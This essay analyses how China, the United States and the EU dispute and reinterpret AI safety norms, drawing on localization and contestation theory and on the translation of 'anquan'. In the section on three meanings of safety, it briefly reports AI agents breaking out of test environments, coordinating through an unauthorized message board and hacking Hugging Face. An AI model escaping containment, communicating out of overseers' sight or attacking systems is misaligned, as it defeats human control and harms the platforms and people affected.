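# How China, the United States and Europe contest and reinterpret each other's AI safety norms

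## AI safety norms and the three powers that dispute them

China, the United States and the European Union write most of the rules that matter to companies building artificial intelligence (AI). All three say that AI should be safe, but they disagree about what safety covers and who decides when a system is safe enough. Each also suspects that the others' safety proposals are partly meant to gain an advantage. Scholars of international relations study such disagreements as disputes about norms, the standards of conduct that states expect of one another.

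At a White House summit in September 2026, China's leader, Xi Jinping, stood beside Donald Trump and said their countries had a responsibility to "ensure the development of AI is always under human control" (The Business Times, *‘Under human control’*, 2026). That morning Trump had posted that he wanted to leave AI, which he now calls "super intelligence", "exactly where it is". He added that China took the same view and that America's guardrail was its Department of Justice. Stan (2026), in *‘Always under human control’*, compares the post with the Chinese foreign ministry's account of the private talks, which says Trump agreed that the two countries should cooperate more on AI. The White House had published no account by the next morning, so the only official record of Trump's agreement was China's.

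Xi's phrase was close to what others had told the UN Security Council a day earlier. Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian computer scientist who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, had spoken there of AI that "demonstrably remains under our control", and Pakistan's foreign minister had asked for human judgment and control. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, concluded that Xi was borrowing the UN's language. This is probably wrong, because China had already told developers to keep AI under human control in its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023. Roytburg argues more convincingly that the wording let Xi appear as the responsible party during a visit in which he also wanted looser American controls on chip exports.

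Rivals who use the same words about AI safety may not agree on the danger or on what to do about it. Speakers at the Security Council attached different duties to human control. *Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council* pairs it with licences for frontier systems and proof, before independent experts, that a system is safe to train and deploy. A Russian diplomat also put human control first but said that each state should settle the controls for itself, according to *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对* (尚 and 谭, 2026), a report for China's state news agency. Xi did not say who would check. Trump refused international regulation in his speech to the General Assembly but did not reject safety as such. He promised in the same speech that the United States would lead "safely and responsibly", in the paraphrase of Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026).

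### Norms, safety commitments and frontier AI

A norm is a shared standard of proper behaviour for a given kind of actor, in this case states and AI developers. A rule that one government imposes on its own companies is a law. It becomes a norm among states when other governments treat it as what a responsible state does and feel some need to explain themselves when they fall short. The ban on chemical weapons is the usual example, because governments that use such weapons nearly always deny it.

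A safety commitment is a stated duty to prevent harm from AI, whether in a law, a declaration or a company pledge. Commitments are easier to study than norms because they are written down and dated, but they are weaker evidence of norms than they look. In June 2026 Trump signed an order asking AI companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess their most advanced models before release. Cameron's *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance* (2026) describes this as a sharp change. A company that agrees has taken on a safety commitment, but it is harder to judge whether the United States now has a norm of testing before release. The White House finalized a voluntary testing framework in August but had not made it public when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) appeared in September, so outsiders could not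 hold the companies or the officials to it.

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, so a model leaves the category when stronger ones arrive, even if the model itself has not changed. A duty that applies only to frontier models falls on a handful of firms in a couple of countries. Some of those firms may benefit from such a duty. Roytburg points out that a few well-funded companies can most easily afford heavy testing and verification, and that OpenAI and Anthropic, which asked the Security Council for such measures, both sell closed models.

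### Three meanings of AI safety

People who say "AI safety" may have in mind product harm, harmful content, or catastrophe.

Product harm is injury or unfairness from an AI system in ordinary use, such as a hiring tool that discriminates or a faulty program inside a machine. The EU regulates it through the "high-risk" categories of the AI Act, its general law on AI. The United States and China also have rules of this kind. The University of Turku's *One Technology, Three Regulatory Paths*, a survey up to April 2026, lists Californian rules that apply discrimination law to AI in employment decisions and describes a Chinese draft on companion chatbots that would limit emotional manipulation and protect minors.

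Political systems make the most difference to norms on harmful content, meaning model output that the authorities consider dangerous or illegal. *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (Wasil and Durgin, 2024) translates parts of a Chinese standard for generative AI from the committee that writes the country's cybersecurity standards. The standard lists content that incites people to subvert state power among the main risks, and it requires providers to suspend a user who enters three illegal or "unhealthy" prompts in a row, or five in one day. European lawmakers are concerned about other kinds of content. In March 2026, both the European Parliament and the member states' governments backed a new ban on sexual images that AI makes of people without their consent.

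Catastrophic risk comes in two forms. In catastrophic misuse, someone uses AI to do enormous damage, for instance by developing a biological weapon. In loss of control, people can no longer direct, correct or stop the system. The Bletchley Declaration, which the United States, China and the EU signed at a British summit in November 2023, covers both in one sentence about intentional misuse and "unintended issues of control". Loss of control was mostly a theoretical concern until July 2026, when AI agents built by OpenAI broke out of their test environments, coordinated through an unauthorized message board and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing open models. The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) summarizes a brief on the episode by the UN's scientific panel. Speakers at the Security Council had the episode fresh in mind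 when they talked about control.

Official texts mix these meanings. Under the Chinese standard that restricts subversive content, providers should also be cautious with models that can deceive people, replicate themselves or modify themselves. An American who hears that China has binding AI safety requirements could think of censorship or of precautions against runaway systems, and would be partly right in either case. Two governments can therefore both endorse AI safety while agreeing on very little, and a government can answer a critic's question about one kind of harm by pointing to its strictness about another.

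### Who speaks for each power

In China, Xi sets the line on AI governance and the foreign ministry promotes it abroad. Vice foreign minister Ma Zhaoxu presented Xi's initiative to the Security Council in September 2025, according to *Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu Attends the Security Council's High-level Meeting* (Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2025). Fu Cong is ambassador to the UN, and Sun Xiaobo spoke as the ministry's Coordinator for AI Affairs in *Remarks by Sun Xiaobo, Coordinator for Artificial Intelligence Affairs* (2026). The Cyberspace Administration, the internet regulator, leads the writing of domestic rules. The Global AI Governance Initiative remains the founding text. It calls for testing according to risk level, open-source sharing and an international body within the UN framework. In 2023 China also signed the Bletchley Declaration, which others had drafted, and it has since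 produced many texts of its own. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang presented a thirteen-point Global AI Governance Action Plan and proposed a new organization, WAICO, which China launched a year later. On 14 September 2026 Chinese authorities issued the third version of their AI Safety Governance Framework, according to *China's AI firms DeepSeek, Moonshot invited to attend UN Security Council meeting* (Zhang, 2026). *China's Pivot on Global AI* (Basu, 2026) describes a move from exporting equipment and technical standards to rewriting global norms. Basu plausibly infers from China's conduct that the purpose is to spread state control over technology, but also finds that developing countries use Chinese AI products without endorsing China's vision.

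The American position has changed the most. Under Joe Biden, an executive order of October 2023 made developers of the most powerful models share safety test results with the government, and a new US AI Safety Institute set out to "lead an inclusive, international network on the science of AI safety". Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office in January 2025, and days later signed a replacement that made American dominance in AI the goal. The next month Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that winning the race came first and, in Basu's summary, that worries about safety were a hindrance. CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals* quotes the AI Action Plan of July 2025, in which officials complained of "burdensome regulations" in international governance efforts and of Chinese Communist Party influence over them. Trump often states the American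 position himself on social media, while Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology adviser, presents it at summits and the UN. "We totally reject global governance of AI," Kratsios said in New Delhi in February 2026, according to AFP's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026).

The administration has partly returned to testing at home, though. It followed the June order on assessments with another in late September, which came with an industry accord. *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reported that Vance used the occasion to praise working with AI companies over regulating them. Biden's institute survives in the Commerce Department as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Its independence is in some doubt because, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), the White House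 has had the center's officials report informally to a White House office.

No one person speaks for the European Union. The Commission proposes laws and enforces much of the AI Act, while António Costa, president of the European Council, speaks for the heads of government. National ministers also have their own platforms, as France's foreign minister did when he chaired the Security Council meeting. Britain, the host at Bletchley, is outside the Union. The EU's main texts are the Charter of Fundamental Rights and the AI Act, and Costa has told other governments that the EU wants "the same ambition at international level", according to a United Nations transcript. The Act took effect in stages. Bans on certain practices applied from February 2025 and duties for general-purpose models from August 2025, with enforcement of those duties a year later. Nearly 1,000 participants helped to draft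 a Code of Practice that providers of the most advanced models can follow to show compliance. In November 2025 the Commission proposed to postpone the high-risk rules from August 2026 to December 2027 for some systems and to August 2028 for others, partly because the technical standards were not ready. Those rules concern product harm, and the duties for frontier models kept to their timetable.

All three powers are divided internally. OpenAI's Sam Altman and Anthropic's Dario Amodei asked the Security Council for common international standards in the same week that their president rejected international control, and Roytburg found that Meta's Mark Zuckerberg differed from both executives. American states also compete with the federal government to set rules. Nearly 40 of them pursued AI legislation in 2025, and the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation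 from a budget bill. In Europe, Parliament and the member states restored some obligations that the Commission had wanted to trim.

Open dissent is harder to find in China, but scientists there often go further than officials. Wasil and Durgin quote computer scientists at Peking University who wrote that an intelligence explosion, a runaway cycle of AI improving AI, would be catastrophic by default. Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang, two prominent figures at Tsinghua University, were among the main signatories of the statements from a series of international scientists' dialogues. One of these statements urged leading developers to spend a third of their AI research budgets on safety. Wasil and Durgin looked for statements of concern rather than a representative sample, so their collection shows that such views exist at senior levels in both countries but not how common they are.

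### Two simple answers

One view is that shared danger can lead powers that distrust each other to adopt shared safety rules. Bengio told the Council that the AI race "threatens every nation" and that everyone loses it. In remarks carried by Reuters' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026), Altman said that rival countries have come together before in the face of a powerful new technology. If this view is right, governments should be moving closer as evidence of danger builds up. They are paying more attention to AI, which came up in 128 of the 194 speeches in the General Assembly's 2026 debate, against five mentions four years earlier. But they still disagree about shared rules, and two months after the Hugging Face break-in, Kratsios was warning the Security Council that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance".

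Another view is that countries use every AI safety rule to compete with one another, and officials on both sides talk as if they believe it. China Daily's *China's ambassador urges equitable access to bridge North-South divide* (2024) reports that Fu Cong told the Security Council in December 2024 that a small number of countries should not determine how the world governs AI, and that China "firmly opposes discriminatory barriers based on ideological differences". Pakistan, a founding member of WAICO, warned in 2026 that safety measures "must not become instruments of denial of technology", which Roytburg took as a reference to American chip controls. *A global AI safety strategy depends on U.S.-China cooperation* (2026), an Associated Press article published by PBS News, reports that each country sees the other as the problem.

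This second answer is hard to disprove, because a sincere proposal usually benefits somebody and a determined sceptic can always find the advantage. It is less convincing for rules that governments direct at their own developers. The Chinese clause on self-replicating models binds providers in China, and the American request for 30 days of testing delays American companies while their Chinese competitors carry on. A sceptic could reply that the testing gives Washington an early look at new hacking tools, which may well be part of the motive. Neither answer easily explains the week of the summit, when Trump told the UN that he rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI (Borenstein, 2026, *Is it 'killer robots' or 'super intelligence'?*) while his Treasury secretary was proposing to China that the two governments notify each other of AI incidents that affect national security.

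## Two theories of how norms are adapted and disputed

Political scientists who study norms seldom choose between shared danger and pure competition as explanations. They look at what happens to a standard as it passes from one government to another. Two bodies of their work are useful for AI safety: one on how governments reshape a foreign norm to fit what they already believe, and one on open disputes about what a norm means or whether it is right. Scholars developed both partly because they found an older model, the norm life cycle, too simple.

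### The norm life cycle

Finnemore and Sikkink (1998), in *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change*, divided the spread of a successful norm into three stages. A norm emerges when campaigners, called norm entrepreneurs, persuade a first group of governments to adopt it. Once enough governments have joined, the norm cascades, and others adopt it quickly, often without pressure from their own citizens, because they want to count as respectable members of international society. In the last stage, internalization, officials follow the norm so automatically that nobody argues about it. Women's suffrage spread in this way. It took more than eighty years, until 1930, for twenty countries to adopt it, all under strong pressure from movements at home. Some 48 more followed in the next twenty years, including countries without such pressure.

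Finnemore and Sikkink estimate that a norm reaches its tipping point, after which it spreads quickly, when roughly a third of all states adopt it, but some states count for more because the norm cannot achieve its purpose without them. The ban on landmines began to spread quickly in 1997, when it had about 60 supporters. France and Britain, which both produced mines, soon joined them, and the ban kept spreading even though the United States stayed out. But so few countries build frontier AI that a safety norm largely fails if either the United States or China rejects it, however many others sign.

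The cascade also depends on motives that are weak between rivals. Finnemore and Sikkink compare it to peer pressure and explain it by the wish for legitimacy, conformity and esteem. Neither Beijing nor Washington looks to the other for any of these, and a leader may even gain at home by defying a rival's standard. The model also leaves little room for states to retreat from a norm. Lake (2025), in *Can Progressives Learn from Constructivist Theories of International Relations?*, complains that his colleagues "study norm cascades, but not reversals". The United States reversed its AI safety policy within days in January 2025.

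One part of Finnemore and Sikkink's method is still worth keeping. They detect a norm by looking for justifications, and they distinguish whether it exists from whether governments obey it. For example, when American officials explained at length why they needed landmines in South Korea, they recognized a norm against mines.

### Localization

In *How Ideas Spread* (2004), the political scientist Amitav Acharya objected that studies of this kind cast international campaigners as teachers and everyone else as pupils. He defines localization as the process in which local actors rework a foreign idea until it agrees substantially with their own beliefs and practices. He took the concept from historians of Southeast Asia, who had found that the region's early rulers sought out Indian ideas. Those rulers welcomed the Hindu notion of a universal sovereign because it raised their authority, but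 they kept their older belief in a ruler's inborn spiritual energy.

His main modern example is common security, a European idea that reached the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) around 1990. It held that adversaries should seek safety together, through inclusive institutions and arms control, instead of relying on a balance of power. Asian officials associated it with the Conference on Security and Cooperation in Europe. The Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev proposed a Pacific version in 1986, and the Canadian and Australian foreign ministers later made similar proposals.

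Localization begins with resistance. ASEAN's members avoided military cooperation with one another, officially aimed to keep outside powers at a distance, and preferred informal consensus to binding rules. The proposals came from outsiders and threatened all of this. "You cannot just take European institutions and plant them in Asia," Ali Alatas, a former Indonesian foreign minister, later told Acharya. Resistance gives way only if some local actors come to see the foreign norm as a means of strengthening their own institutions. According to Acharya, this requires that part of the local order remains strong while another part has lost credibility or no longer copes with events. In ASEAN, the principle of noninterference in one another's affairs was strong, but the aim of excluding outside powers was already in doubt because Singapore and Thailand wanted closer defence ties with the United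 States.

Local people, whom Acharya calls insider proponents, then have to take the initiative and present the idea as valuable to their own society. They must be credible enough that colleagues cannot easily dismiss them as stooges of a foreign power, and it helps if their society has a reputation for being unique. A network of ASEAN think tanks took on this role. In 1991 it published a paper urging a regional security dialogue, and an outsiders' proposal began to look like a local one. Australia's foreign minister, Gareth Evans, helped by dropping the comparison with Europe and praising ASEAN's own record.

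The next step is grafting and pruning. Grafting attaches the foreign norm to a local one with a similar aim, and pruning removes whatever does not fit. ASEAN already refused to become a military bloc, so a norm against deterrence could be grafted onto that refusal. The think tanks and their Western partners renamed the idea "cooperative security". They kept its inclusiveness and its rejection of deterrence, but cut the legalistic measures and the link between regional security and domestic politics. In Acharya's account, the norm's core attributes must survive pruning. The local order must also survive, with the borrowed norm supplementing it.

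Acharya calls the final step amplification. Local actors build new institutions from the mix of foreign and local norms, and their own older practices gain recognition abroad. That recognition is also his last condition for success. One such institution, the ASEAN Regional Forum, first met in Bangkok in 1994 and included the United States, China, Japan and Russia. ASEAN gave up its aim of keeping outside powers away and in return led a security body for the whole Asia-Pacific. The Forum endorsed ASEAN's own treaty as a code of conduct, and noninterference remained the highest-ranking norm.

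A few years later ASEAN rejected another foreign norm. After the Asian financial crisis of 1997, Thailand's foreign minister, Surin Pitsuwan, proposed "flexible engagement", under which members could comment openly on each other's domestic affairs when these affected their neighbours. The idea drew on the norm of humanitarian intervention, from which Pitsuwan had pruned coercion and sanctions. Even so, it met none of Acharya's conditions. Noninterference, the norm it challenged, remained strong, and Singapore's foreign minister credited it with the absence of war between members. The proposal's main supporters, Pitsuwan and Malaysia's Anwar Ibrahim, were regarded by their peers as agents of the West. ASEAN had no earlier commitment to human rights or democracy on which to graft the idea. Members also saw no prestige in it and feared that it would anger China and wreck the Forum. Pitsuwan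 dropped the term at a ministers' meeting in Manila in July 1998.

Acharya uses this pair of cases to argue against explanations based on power. The United States at first opposed cooperative security, and flexible engagement was closer to its own style of diplomacy, so American preferences would have produced the opposite result. Regime interests are harder for him to rule out. Several ASEAN governments were authoritarian and had good reason to fear discussion of their domestic affairs. Acharya replies that noninterference already contained this interest, and that Thailand and the Philippines kept to the consensus against their own preferences. This does not separate belief from interest, because either would lead to the same refusal. Within each case, every condition also points the same way, so the two cases cannot show which condition mattered. His four steps are therefore more reliable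 as a list of things to look for than as a way to predict outcomes.

Localization concerns norms that a region takes in. Acharya later used the term "norm subsidiarity" to describe how weaker states also send norms out. He argues that local actors write their own rules to protect their autonomy from domination, neglect or abuse by more powerful states. His main case is the 1955 Bandung conference of Asian and African countries. A group of leaders around India's Jawaharlal Nehru used it to build a norm against the great powers' Cold War alliances, especially the US-backed Southeast Asia Treaty Organization.

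Zimmermann, Deitelhoff and Lesch (2017) argue in *Unlocking the Agency of the Governed* that studies of localization show how local actors adapt or reject a global norm at home but seldom trace any effect on the norm itself. Acharya says in a note that localization need not be a two-way process. Leaving out that effect may be acceptable for ASEAN in the 1990s, but it is a serious omission for China, which has a permanent seat on the Security Council and can bring its domestic reading of a safety principle back to the UN as draft language for everyone.

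### Contestation

The political scientist Antje Wiener argues that a norm gains legitimacy when the people who must live under it can regularly take part in disputes about its meaning. People in different places interpret the same words through different experiences, so no norm has a single fixed meaning everywhere. Her book *A Theory of Contestation* (2014) separates broad norms, which nearly everyone accepts in principle, from detailed procedures, which can seem arbitrary to people who had no part in writing them. She wants the people affected to close the gap by debating principles more specific than the norms but more general than the procedures. In AI safety, a government may accept the broad norm of human control but resent a procedure, such as a fixed period for testing a model, that others designed without its participation.

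Some dispute over norms is unavoidable. Stimmer, in *The Politics of International Norms*, points out that drafters cannot foresee every situation. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, for example, predates the internet, and governments now disagree over whether its right to privacy protects people abroad from mass surveillance. Negotiators also often need vague wording to reach agreement. Orchard and Wiener (2024), in *Social in Practice, Contested in Principle*, report that the field as a whole has moved away from treating norms as fixed understandings that everyone shares.

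*Contestation 'all the way down'?* (2016) argues that Wiener does not follow her premise through and ends up treating norms as facts and dispute as an interruption of their normal state. A more practical worry is that dispute improves a norm only if the parties want the norm to work. A government that wants to delay a safety rule can ask for more inclusive dialogue indefinitely.

Nicole Deitelhoff and Lisbeth Zimmermann, of the Peace Research Institute Frankfurt, distinguish two kinds of dispute over norms in *Things We Lost in the Fire*, a 2013 working paper that became a journal article in 2018. In applicatory contestation, the parties accept the norm but argue about whether it covers a situation or what it requires there. In validity contestation, at least one party denies that the norm's core claim is right. A government that insists its harsh interrogation methods are not torture contests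 application, because it still treats torture as forbidden. A government that says torture is acceptable contests validity. Deitelhoff and Zimmermann argue that disputes over application do not call the norm itself into question, while long disputes over validity often weaken it.

Zimmermann, Deitelhoff and colleagues (2023) then examined the argument in a larger comparison, *International Norm Disputes*, which covered four contemporary norms: the prohibition of torture, the responsibility to protect, the duty to prosecute that the International Criminal Court embodies, and the moratorium on commercial whaling. It also covered two historical cases: privateering, in which governments licensed private ships to seize enemy merchant vessels, and the transatlantic slave trade. Both practices were once lawful and lost that standing in the nineteenth century. According to PRIF's *The Link between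 Contestation and Norm Robustness*, the aim was to find out whether dispute always weakens a norm or can reinforce it by keeping it in use.

Norms were likely to weaken when challengers attacked the validity of the norms' core claims. They stayed robust when challengers disputed only how to apply them, unless the dispute became permanent. This exception implies that a government could weaken a norm without rejecting it, by objecting to each application in turn.

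Zimmermann and colleagues also asked why disputes over how a norm applies become disputes over whether it is valid. In the contemporary cases, the shift came from perceptions of how fair international institutions' procedures were, while in the historical cases the relative power of the challengers mattered. The International Criminal Court, whose early cases all concerned Africans, is an example of how perceived unfairness can have this effect. *Contestation from Within* (Lesch, Zimmermann and Deitelhoff, 2024) found that African objections to the duty to prosecute became more radical and spread into a broader challenge to international criminal justice, while American objections to the torture prohibition did not spread. It attributes this difference to hierarchy, which is steep around the duty to prosecute and gentler in the committees that supervise human rights treaties.

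Perceived unfairness should matter for AI, since China's ambassador to the UN has long complained that a few countries want to decide for everyone. If the Frankfurt findings carry over, governments that would otherwise have disputed only the details of a safety norm could attack the norm itself because a few countries wrote it. But fair procedures matter only in institutions whose procedures have real effects, and the UN's Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue on AI, which the General Assembly created in August 2025, cannot bind anyone. The historical finding about power may therefore be the better guide to what happens when Washington or Beijing attacks a norm. Six cases are not many, though, and the causation could run the other way, with governments denying that a norm is right because they can already see it failing.

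### A test for sorting reactions to a norm

Both theories are easier to use as a short series of questions about how a government reacts to a norm. The analyst first writes down the norm's core claim in words its supporters would accept, then asks whether the government keeps that claim, whether it changes the scope or the actors who bear the duty, whether it denies that the claim is right, and whether its conduct matches its words.

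| Core claim | Scope and duty-bearer | Reaction |
|---|---|---|
| Government keeps it | Reshapes them at home to fit existing beliefs | Localization |
| Government keeps it | Disputes them openly with other governments | Applicatory contestation |
| Government denies that it is right | Makes no difference | Validity contestation |
| Government passes over it and promotes another standard | Sets its own | Rival norm |

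Localization and applicatory contestation often occur together, because a government that has reshaped a norm for domestic use may then defend its version abroad. One can usually tell them apart by audience, taking a regulation addressed to domestic companies as evidence of localization and a speech against another country's reading of the norm as evidence of contestation.

The question about conduct applies to every row of the table. Lake uses the term "preference falsification" for complying with a norm and praising it in public without believing in it. Support that looked solid may collapse once people find out how many others were pretending. He was writing mostly about individuals in American domestic politics, and governments are harder to surprise, but an official endorsement of AI safety could be just as insincere. A company delaying a release, or a regulator refusing one, would be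 better evidence of support for the norm. Bad conduct does not prove that the norm is absent, as the landmine case shows.

Stimmer's theory allows a finer analysis of speeches because it divides a norm into a frame, which is the justification, and a claim, which is the action that should follow. Agreement on both brings norm clarification, agreement on the frame alone brings norm recognition, and agreement on the claim alone brings norm neglect. Disagreement on both brings norm impasse, as in the Falkland Islands dispute, where Britain appeals to self-determination and Argentina to sovereignty. Stimmer finds that a shared frame makes an outcome more stable. Under her classification, the Security Council speakers on human control of AI had reached norm recognition at most.

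### China and the responsibility to protect

Surin Pitsuwan, whose proposal for flexible engagement failed in ASEAN, later advised the international commission that coined the phrase "responsibility to protect". UN members adopted the norm at their 2005 World Summit. Under the summit text, each state must protect its population from genocide, war crimes, ethnic cleansing and crimes against humanity. If peaceful means are inadequate and national authorities are "manifestly failing" to do so, other states say they are prepared to act together through the Security Council, case by case.

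China joined the consensus in 2005 and voted for a Security Council resolution reaffirming the norm in April 2006. It has therefore kept the core claim, at least formally.

China has disputed the scope of the duty. It puts the duty first on the state concerned, and it wants outsiders to act only with the Council's authority and preferably with the host government's consent. In August 2006 it abstained on a resolution to send UN peacekeepers to Darfur because the text did not make their deployment conditional on Sudan's consent. A year later it voted for a joint UN and African Union force that Sudan had accepted. In March 2011 the Council authorized military action to protect civilians in Libya. China abstained again, partly citing the wishes of the Arab League. NATO's air campaign continued until rebels overthrew Muammar Gaddafi, and Chinese officials complained that the intervening states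 had exceeded their mandate. From October 2011 China joined Russia in vetoing several draft resolutions on Syria.

In 2012 Ruan Zongze, of a think tank under the Chinese foreign ministry, proposed a revision of the "responsibility to protect" called "responsible protection". Intervening states would have to exhaust diplomacy first, aim to prevent a humanitarian disaster without overthrowing a government, and accept UN supervision. Ruan kept the national government's duty and added duties for the interveners, so his proposal changed who has duties under the norm as well as its scope.

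China has not denied that governments should protect people from mass atrocities. It came closest in May 2021, when 15 states, including China, voted against a General Assembly resolution that made the responsibility to protect an annual agenda item, and 115 voted for it. China's vote was about the agenda rather than the norm itself, but it fits poorly with a wish to refine the norm through discussion.

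China has mostly acted in line with its own reading of the norm. It pressed Sudan to accept the Darfur force and sent engineers to it. But on Syria it blocked drafts that did not authorize force, which goes further than a concern about military intervention would require. The case is best classed as applicatory contestation, though the dispute has lasted two decades and looks close to permanent, which seriously complicates that classification.

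The result also depends on how one states the core claim. China accepts the claim if it is that every government must protect its people. But if the claim is that outsiders must act when a government attacks its own people, China's insistence on consent removes most of its content, and the disagreement is close to a dispute over validity. Scholars have not settled the matter. *Taking stock of theories around norm contestation* applies a version of the same distinction to this norm and finds the newer idea of robustness useful only for judging how strong a norm is.

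### When each power both makes and takes norms

Acharya's theory separates outside norm-makers from local norm-takers. The responsibility to protect already fits this division poorly, because China both agreed to the 2005 text and criticized its use. In AI safety, China, the United States and the EU all make and take norms at the same time. In 2023, for example, China launched its own initiative and signed the Bletchley declaration within a few weeks. When two texts overlap, an analyst may not be able to establish who adapted whose idea, as with Roytburg's guess about the origin of Xi's phrase on human control.

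Concern for status may also discourage rivals from adopting each other's norms. ASEAN gained standing by borrowing cooperative security, and Acharya thinks such gains help explain why local actors borrow. Finnemore and Sikkink add that norms spread more easily when others see the states behind them as successful models. A state that adopts a rival's norm therefore helps present that rival as a model. If Beijing openly adopted an American safety standard, it would concede some leadership to Washington, and an American president would find it at least as awkward to adopt a Chinese one. This loss of status is an inference from the theories, since neither Acharya nor Finnemore and Sikkink set out to measure it. Concern for status could also encourage adoption, because Finnemore and Sikkink expect governments that are anxious about their reputation to embrace new norms most eagerly.

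Acharya's own material contains one way round the problem. Neither the United States nor China wanted a regional security forum at first. Washington worried about its bilateral alliances, and Beijing worried that neighbours would combine against its territorial claims. Both joined the forum after ASEAN had remade the norm. Chinese officials told Acharya in 1999 that it mattered to them that the forum would not undertake defence cooperation or give the United States a privileged role. Each rival could accept ASEAN's design without accepting the other's. China similarly respected the Arab League's wishes on Libya. A middle power or a UN body could perhaps play ASEAN's part for AI.

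The Forum accepted weak rules to secure its membership. It has no inspections, relies on voluntary compliance, and had no secretariat when Acharya wrote. Intrusive checks like those in the European original would probably have deterred Beijing. Bengio's demand for independent proof of safety is the kind of requirement an intermediary would be tempted to prune.

A rival can also avoid the loss of status by issuing its own standard. Acharya's concept of subsidiarity only partly fits this case, because it describes weak states defending themselves against strong ones. The political science paper *Alternate Norms* extends the idea to regional and global powers, which build parallel norms and institutions to establish their own primacy. Chinese officials can describe an AI charter as a defence of developing countries' autonomy, while American officials, especially those who think all safety proposals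 are strategic, can describe it as a bid for leadership. The charter's wording is unlikely to settle which description is right. It would help more to know whether China accepts the costs that the charter would impose on Chinese companies.

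## What "safety" means in Chinese, American and European policy

A foreign norm usually reaches a government in translation. In Acharya's account of localization, local people decide to adapt an idea to their own beliefs. Translators change the idea before anyone adapts or disputes it, often without meaning to, because the nearest word in their language may already refer to a different set of problems. An American official who writes "AI safety" may be thinking of a model that helps someone make a pathogen. A reader in Beijing who sees the Chinese translation, *rengong zhineng anquan*, may think of leaked data, rumours that unsettle the public or dependence on foreign chips.

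### One Chinese word for safety and security

*Anquan* (安全) covers both "safety" and "security", so Chinese speakers need additional words to distinguish them. English speakers mostly use "safety" for accidents and unintended harm, and "security" for protection against people who mean harm. The distinction matters because a safety measure can weaken security. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face's staff tried to defend themselves with closed American models, but the models' safeguards blocked them. Roytburg reports that the company's chief executive, Clément Delangue, told the Security Council that his team had turned to an open Chinese model instead.

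German *Sicherheit* and French *sécurité* also cover both safety and security, so using a single word for both is not in itself a sign of authoritarian politics. The German and French texts of the EU's AI Act are as legally valid as the English one. Official doctrine gives *anquan* its political range. China's 2015 National Security Law defines national *anquan* as the absence of danger to a list of interests that begins with the state's political power and goes on to include sovereignty, territory, the people's welfare and economic development.

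Chinese officials usually pair *anquan* with development. The 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative calls on countries to put "equal emphasis on development and security". An official can cite this pairing to justify controls on AI, or to resist controls that would slow growth. Because *anquan* can be translated as "security" or "safety", the choice of English word affects how foreigners understand the pairing. "Development and security" suggests economic growth and defence, while "development and safety" suggests innovation with precautions.

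Official translators rendered *anquan* as "security" in the Initiative but as "safety" in the AI Safety Governance Framework, the domestic document on AI risks. China's counterpart to the Western AI safety institutes, launched in February 2025, has a Chinese name that puts development before *anquan*. Its English name, the China AI Safety and Development Association, puts safety first, which probably helps foreign institutes recognize it as a similar body.

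Translating *anquan* as "safe" or "secure" can greatly change a text's reputation. In 2015 American business groups objected to Chinese rules that steered banks towards "secure and controllable" (*anquan kekong*) technology, which the groups took to mean Chinese technology. In 2019 a Chinese expert committee included the same phrase in its ethical principles for AI. *Confucius, Cyberpunk and Mr. Science* (Fung and Etienne, 2021) translates it as "safe and controllable" and places it beside the EU's "technical robustness and safety", where it looks harmless.

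Fung and Etienne compared the two sets of principles and found that similar headings covered different duties. The European text requires AI processes to be transparent, while the Chinese text says developers should keep improving transparency. Both protect privacy, but the Chinese principle targets companies and criminals and does not restrict the state's access to data. Fung and Etienne attribute the differences to Confucian and Enlightenment traditions. This explanation is less convincing because they also note that Japan, which shares much of the Confucian heritage, has low trust in its government.

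### One clause, two readings

In July 2024 the Communist Party's Central Committee adopted a resolution on reform that includes the clause 建立人工智能安全监管制度, literally "establish an AI *anquan* supervision system". *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) quotes an English version in which the Party will "institute oversight systems to ensure the safety of artificial intelligence".

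If *anquan* means "safety" here, the clause is a promise of something like a drug regulator for AI, with tests before release and inspections afterwards. The surrounding paragraph supports this reading because it also deals with the safety of food and medicines. If *anquan* means "security", the clause is a promise of state control over a technology that enemies or dissidents could use. This reading also has support, because the paragraph belongs to a chapter on modernizing the national security system, and the first half of the same sentence calls for stronger *wangluo anquan*, or cybersecurity. The translators rendered *anquan* as "security" before the comma and as "safety" after it.

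Siddiqui and colleagues cite the clause alongside Biden's executive order as a sign that both leaderships saw a need to manage AI risks. The comparison is reasonable, but the two texts look more alike in English than they do when the clause is read in Chinese. Chinese regulators' later demands are better evidence of what the Party meant. Their standard for generative AI covers both subversive content and models that copy themselves, so the Party's drafters probably never had to choose between the two readings.

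### A count of the words around "safety"

Guo and Zhang (2026) tried to measure such differences in *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*. They collected official AI policy texts from the EU, the United States and China for 2023 to 2025 and built a word network for each. They first joined fixed phrases such as "high risk" into single terms and used a dictionary of more than 200 policy terms to help divide the Chinese text into words. They then moved a 15-term window, by their estimate roughly the length of a complex clause, along the text and linked terms that appeared together in it more often than chance would predict. For a few essential terms, such as "AI" and "safety", they also kept links based on raw counts.

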